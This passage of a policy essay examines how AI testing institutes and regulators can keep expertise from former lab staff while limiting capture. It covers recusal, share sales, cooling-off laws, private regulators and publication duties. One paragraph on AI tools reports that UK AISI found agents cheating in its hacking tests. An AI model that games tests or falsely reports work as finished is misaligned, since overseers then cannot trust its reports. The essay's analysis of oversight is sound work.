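However, von Knebel lists the same drug fees as an example of capture, noting that they have coincided with faster approvals and more drugs later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Compulsory fees would stop one lab from punishing its examiner by leaving, but an agency that depends on a whole industry's money may still be reluctant to upset it. Philanthropy is hardly a safer source, since Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it "unpredictable and insufficient".

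The Federation of American Scientists wants the clearinghouse partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politicians. But a federal clearinghouse would face political pressure too, since a White House that can tell the US testing centre to stop publishing could also try to influence who gets accredited.

### Letting private bodies regulate

Ball would give private bodies a larger role. A government commission would license several private regulators, and each AI company could join the one it preferred or none at all. The regulator would set technical standards and audit its members once a year. In return, victims could not sue a certified company for harm its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

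Ball expects private regulators to adopt new technology faster than government agencies and to be better funded. He notes that the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls remained short of money even though both parties supported its work.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end legal protection for every company that regulator had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But if three of the largest labs used the same regulator, the commission might be unwilling to expose all three to lawsuits because of one lab's failure.

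Private regulators would probably need lab alumni too. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, barring recent lab employees from regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from industry.

The government would also need experts to watch the regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled this kind of market mathematically in *Both Eyes Open*, though in their version companies had to have a regulator. They found that paying regulators only for the violations they catch is a mistake. Companies behave well when a capable regulator is watching, so the regulator catches nobody, earns nothing, and stops investing in good tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something.

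Suppose a regulator receives £3 million a year to oversee a company, and good tests cost £1 million. If it buys the tests, the company behaves and the regulator keeps £2 million. If it doesn't, the company cuts corners, and the regulator keeps all £3 million unless the government notices, in which case it keeps nothing. If the government notices only 20% of the time, the regulator will skip the tests, because doing so earns it £2.4 million on average. The government must notice more than a third of the time for buying the tests to earn the regulator more.

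### What the law can replace

A lab alumnus knows what a company is likely to have and where to look for it. Government can use legal powers to get some of that knowledge.

| What an insider might know | Legal substitute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests the lab ran, and when it stopped | A duty to disclose tests and results | Judging whether more effort would have changed the result |
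| That a version without safeguards exists | A right to inspect and test models | The skill to test it well |
| That staff raised doubts that managers ignored | Protection for whistleblowers | Someone still has to come forward |
| How models tend to fail during training | None | Experience |

Whistleblowers have an advantage over alumni because they know what the lab is doing now. They can also identify a particular document for a regulator with the right powers to demand. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. But an oversight body can't count on a whistleblower coming forward before every launch.

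A right to information is of little use if nobody can produce the information. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer to handle requests for data on its automated system. When the state auditor requested data, the agency failed to provide complete, credible data on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

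How much a law can replace the expertise of lab alumni depends on its details. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. California has created an official status for evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire one. Labs also try to influence these details. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

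UK AISI and the US testing centre lack such powers, so they have a greater need than the AI Office for people who know what to ask for.

### Can AI tools make up for a small staff?

Ball predicts that AI agents will let small teams of regulators do much more. If he is right, the shortage of experts will matter less. UK AISI already sends chatbots thousands of automated prompts, far more than its testers could write by hand.

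The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR and Redwood Research used AI agents in their investigation at OpenAI, which let a small team attempt a job otherwise too big for it, but the agents were often unreliable. UK AISI found cheating in its hacking tests, which is another reason to check an agent's work when it reports that a test is finished. No oversight body seems to have published a comparison of its work with and without AI agents.

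The best AI agents are the labs' products. A government that used a lab's model to examine that lab would depend on it in a new way, and might reveal its questions to the company. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would probably be several months behind the lab's.

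## Which rules could keep the expertise and limit capture?

Rules can remove an official's financial reasons to favour a lab much more easily than they can change how the official thinks. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* suggests addressing the revolving door through stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, AI training for government ethics offices, and better pay and working conditions for regulators. It offers no remedy for cultural capture and calls for more research on it.

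### Selling shares

Recruits who sell their shares in AI labs no longer stand to lose money by reporting honestly on them. In June 2023, Ian Hogarth agreed to sell shares as a condition of chairing the taskforce that grew into UK AISI. According to the science department's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in three AI companies, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to gain nothing personally from his shares in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department considered it outside the taskforce's scope.

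The agreement set the price at the shares' value on the day he became chair, not the day he sold them. Otherwise he could have profited from anything that raised Anthropic's value in between, including his own taskforce's announcements.

The sale has probably cost Hogarth a lot of money. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported in 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion, 225 times as much. The register doesn't give the size of his stake. At $900 billion, a $100,000 stake would be worth $22.5 million if Anthropic had issued no new shares. If new shares had halved the investor's portion of the company, the stake would be worth about $11 million, more than 50 years' pay at the institute's top salary. Hogarth called the sale an "expensive" choice but the right one, and said that with a mortgage it "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

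Requiring recruits to sell their shares in AI labs will deter some of them, probably including many of the most experienced, since people who joined a lab early tend to own the most. A government could instead let recruits keep their shares if they step aside from decisions about their former lab. But a finding about a rival can also change the value of those shares, so they would have to step aside from much more than tests of their former lab's models.

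Selling shares doesn't remove the influence of future pay or old loyalties. The SEC accountants who overlooked errors had no money at stake. Outsiders also need to see the terms of conflict-of-interest agreements to judge whether they are adequate. In October 2023 Sarah Munby, then the science department's most senior official, told a House of Lords committee that she couldn't publish Hogarth's agreement because it was commercially sensitive. The department's register now lists the main terms, apparently without harming anyone's business, so the department could probably have published them at the start.

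### Who should step aside?

Recusal is meant to stop loyalty to a former employer from affecting a verdict, but the more companies the rule covers, the more experts it excludes. Suppose an institute with eight senior evaluators has to test a model from lab A. Two of the evaluators came from lab A, two from lab B, one from lab C and three from elsewhere. If the rule bars evaluators only from testing a former employer's models, two step aside and six remain. If it also bars them from testing models from that employer's rivals, the three from labs B and C step aside too, leaving three.

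If each test needs four senior evaluators, the wider rule prevents the institute from testing any of the three labs. The institute's five lab alumni could never work on the models they know best, so the rule would amount to a ban on hiring them. Under the narrower rule, the institute could test labs A and B at the same time, with each lab's alumni working on the other's model.

The narrower rule is the better choice for testers. No lab will complain that a report about its own model is too kind. But if a tester hired from lab A is too hard on lab B, lab B will see the detailed findings and have every reason to contest the unfair ones.

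Recusal should last longer than it usually does. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that SEC review teams caught 32% of errors when nobody on the team had worked for the company's auditor, but only 16% to 19% when somebody had. An earlier version of the study reported a smaller reduction of 30%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. New SEC accountants had a 3% chance of reviewing one of their old firm's clients in their first year and a 25% chance in their second. With four big firms, random assignment would produce roughly 25%, so the SEC seems to have stopped keeping accountants away from their old firms' clients after a year, even though the effect was strongest during the first three to five years.

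Kubic and colleagues found that the effect was weaker among accountants who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC. An AI oversight body could therefore set a shorter recusal for a former lab employee who has since spent a few years at a university or nonprofit.

Under a three-year recusal, someone on a two-year posting would never test a former employer's models. The institute could still use some of their knowledge by letting them tell colleagues which documents to request and which tests the lab may have skipped. Someone else would judge the lab's answers.

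Recusal rules often leave gaps. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, pointed out that the recusal requirement for presidential appointees applied only to a "particular matter involving specific parties", such as a contract or grant. Under a rule like that, a former lab employee would have to sit out a test of that lab's model but could write the testing standard for every lab. The private evaluator Apollo Research stops anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). That rule might not cover a former employee who had sold all their shares.

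Recusal also suits testers better than directors. A director who steps aside from work on one leading lab's models misses a large part of the job, and the deputy who takes over still reports to the director. A government department approved a recusal plan for Matt Clifford's two jobs, but the plan ended five days after it became public, The Next Web reported.

### Do cooling-off laws change conduct?

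American cooling-off rules mostly restrict lobbying, so a tester could leave government and immediately start work as a lab researcher. Senior officials may not lobby their former agency for a year, and cabinet members and others at that level may not lobby the executive branch for two years, according to Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door Report*.

Some officials rearrange their careers to avoid these rules. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses the records of 22 million federal employees. The one-year restriction applies above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, and in 33 agencies unusually many people earned just below it. The paper estimates that 49% of staff in those agencies gave up pay to stay under the threshold, losing $6,400 on average. The July 2023 draft, *Closing the Revolving Door*, had put the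 share at 31% and the average loss at $11,000.

The best evidence that cooling-off rules change conduct comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt until 2013. After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers with salaries above the rule's threshold increased their enforcement activity. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that lawyers who left for specialist defence firms had been tougher than their colleagues. Both findings could be true if the hope of a private job makes lawyers start fewer cases but pursue those cases more aggressively.

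Evidence from American electricity regulation is less encouraging. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared states that adopted revolving-door laws at different times between 1960 and 1996. If the laws made regulators stricter, electricity prices should have fallen. Prices for industrial customers fell relative to their trend for a few years, but prices for households and shops did not. Regulators in states with these laws served shorter terms and were less likely to take private jobs afterwards. Shorter terms would hurt an AI institute, because testers would leave at about the time their loyalty to former employers was fading.

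Cooling-off laws can also deter people from public service. In a 2025 study of state legislatures, summarised in a Cato Institute brief, Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that the laws reduced the number of new candidates per district by about 13%, or 0.12 from an average of 0.91. Moderates were more likely than others to stay away. The evidence on whether the laws put off better-educated candidates was mixed. AI testers do different work from legislators, but they too may value public office partly for the career it leads to.

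Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare possible reforms:

| Reform | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

Better detection loses the most recruits, but it also reduces leniency much more, by about 12% for each 1% of recruits lost, compared with about 4% for the longer restriction. These estimates are for the whole federal workforce. AI specialists have much better-paid alternatives, so stricter rules might deter more of them.

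A ban on taking lab jobs would be harsher than a ban on lobbying, but it might not much reduce the temptation to be lenient. In the earlier example, leniency was worth £128,250 to a tester who expected to spend three years at a lab. If a one-year ban cut those three years to two, leniency would still be worth £85,500. If the job started a year later but lasted as long, the ban would hardly change the incentive. Yet the ban would cost honest and lenient testers alike a year's lab salary.

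British officials also face a case-by-case review when they leave government. In its *Advice Letter* on Rishi Sunak's post at Anthropic, the reviewing committee took into account that his dealings with the company had been limited and that he had met the company once, at a roundtable. A tester might deal with a lab's staff every week for two years. A review could not clear that tester on the grounds of limited contact, so it would have to examine the tester's decisions.

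### Job talks and borrowed staff

Requiring officials to disclose job talks is less restrictive than a ban and more directly targets favours for future employers. Officials would report talks with an AI company and stop working on its models until the talks end. American law already requires officials to recuse themselves during job negotiations, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials.

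There seems to be no study of how well this works, and the patent research suggests that the duty starts too late. Examiners favoured law firms that might later hire them, before any job talks that a rule could have covered. But if the duty began with a recruiter's first email, an institute might have nobody left to test the companies that recruit most actively. Starting the duty when someone agrees to an interview would be more workable.

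The records would also let an institute go back and check whether the tester treated the lab differently in the months before talks began. At present, outsiders see only that the tester has taken a new job.

Staff whom a lab lends to government have a conflict of interest even without job talks, because the lab will be their next employer. UK AISI takes some people on secondment, according to a job advertisement reposted by Jobs Radar, but the advertisement doesn't say where they come from. Borrowed lab staff could reasonably build software or train colleagues, but they shouldn't judge their own lab or its competitors.

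### Mixed teams and separate decisions

Mixed teams combine lab alumni with people from universities, intelligence agencies and the civil service. They are the most plausible remedy for shared assumptions, since an outsider may ask why everyone treats 200 attempts as unrealistic. They work more slowly, because outsiders have to learn how the tests work and alumni have to explain choices that seem obvious to them.

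The SEC results are a reason not to rely on mixed teams. Teams with one connected accountant did much worse than teams with none, so the other members evidently didn't make up for that person's blind spots. But those teams were only narrowly mixed, since about 76% of the staff who conducted the reviews had a Big Four background and so most had similar training. Geoffrey Irving changed his mind while working among lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers, though one person's experience is weak evidence.

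Outsiders are more useful if they give their opinion before hearing the alumni's. Otherwise a junior civil servant is likely to defer to a well-known researcher. The paired verdicts used to detect bias would also show where the two groups disagree.

Separating testers from decision-makers keeps a lenient tester from clearing a model alone and stops a minister who wants a particular answer from writing the test report. The separation would have spared Jade Leung the awkward position of advising the prime minister on her own institute's findings. The AI Office already has a version of this, because its staff do the supervisory work and the Commission formally decides on fines.

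Separating the people who test models from those who make decisions slows decisions and leaves the decision-makers with less understanding. Someone who wasn't present for the tests may not realise that a model failed because the testers stopped early. The separation also fails if testers send only a conclusion, because a decision-maker who reads "low practical risk" has in effect let the tester decide. Testers should report the number of attempts, the budget and the result, and leave others to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

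### A duty to publish

Publication makes every other safeguard easier to check. It exposes weak testing, discourages labs from asking for softer wording, and makes it harder for politicians to bury a result. No study of AI testing shows that publication reduces leniency. The indirect evidence is Kalmenovitz and colleagues' estimate of the effect of better detection, and the accuracy of rating analysts whose mistakes eventually came to light.

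The American centre shows why this duty has to be in law. After White House officials told it to stop publishing reviews, Budd could only ask them to relent. He also noted that the new executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share its classified assessments with AI developers and researchers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the permanent legal basis in the House committee's bill, but even that wouldn't be enough if officials could still decide case by case whether to release the results.

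A sensible rule would require the institute to publish a short summary of each test within a fixed time of the model's release. The summary would cover what the testers examined, how many hours and attempts they used, what they found and whether the lab fixed it, but could leave out the method. The lab could correct factual errors, but the institute would keep a record of the lab's comments and any changes made in response.

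Some findings would be dangerous to publish even in summary. A parliamentary committee could read those in private, but only if the institute responds to Parliament promptly. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained that UK AISI took almost two months to answer its request for a meeting and then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The institute had just had an accident and a change of director, so this may have been disorganisation rather than evasion.

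The duty could fail if officials classified nearly everything or published summaries too vague to inform anyone. A rule that lists the required figures is harder to evade than a general promise of openness.

### Protection from political dismissal

The removal of Collin Burns after four days shows how little protection the head of the American centre has. A fixed term, with dismissal only for published reasons, would stop a government from replacing a director whose findings it dislikes. It would also help recruitment, since a researcher is more likely to give up a lab job and shares for a post that will last. The drawback is that a government couldn't easily remove a director who really was lenient.

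Independence from politicians can also make the revolving door worse. The agencies where officials most often held down their pay to protect their job prospects tended to have more power to act without political approval, such as by filing lawsuits or writing rules. Labs probably value former officials from powerful agencies more highly. This pattern is a reason to combine independence with publication, though it doesn't prove that independence caused leniency.

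A secure job also offers little protection if a government can bypass the person who holds it, as the White House reportedly did by asking the centre's officials to report to it informally. A law would have to require that instructions to the centre be in writing, but ministers or presidents could still cut its budget.

### Two packages

A testing institute and a regulator that can impose fines need different combinations of these rules. The institute needs many scarce specialists, and a lenient tester can do only limited damage if others review the work. At the regulator, a few officials make decisions that can be worth enormous sums. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover, for example, would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

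| Rule | Testing institute | Regulator that can fine |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in labs | Sell at their value on appointment | The same |
| Recusal | Three years from judging a former employer; advice to colleagues allowed | Five years from investigating or deciding on a former employer |
| After leaving | No lobbying of the institute for a year; free to take any job | The same for technical staff; a paid year before any lab job for those who decide cases |
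| Job talks | Report on agreeing to an interview, and step aside from that lab | The same |
| Teams | At least one person without a lab background; some separate verdicts on the same evidence | Technical, legal and economic staff on each case |
| Publication | A summary of every test, by a fixed date | Reasons for every fine and every decision to close a case |
| Separation | One group runs the test, and another approves the report | Investigators present evidence, and other officials decide |
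| Dismissal | Fixed term for the director | Fixed terms for those who decide cases |

Labs could respond to the first package by refusing to share their models. UK AISI depends on their consent, and the British government told Parliament in March 2026 that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". If compulsory summaries led one lab to withdraw, the public would have better information about the remaining labs but lose the fixes that the institute's tests prompt at that lab. Giving labs time to fix flaws before publication would reduce this risk, and a public list of untested models would make refusal more embarrassing. Only a legal right of access would remove the risk, and a single country might struggle to enforce it. Publication is still worth the risk if the summaries stay short, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the institute is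 careful or lenient.

The second package could reduce conflicts of interest but leave a regulator with too few experts. The AI Office already struggles to hire because its pay is modest and its procedures are slow, and five-year recusals would make each former lab employee less useful to it. Paying departing decision-makers for a year would cost little compared with the fines at stake, and limiting the job ban to them would spare most recruits. However, those decision-makers would rely on technical investigators who could still go straight to a lab, so a company seeking a favour would have more reason to court those investigators.
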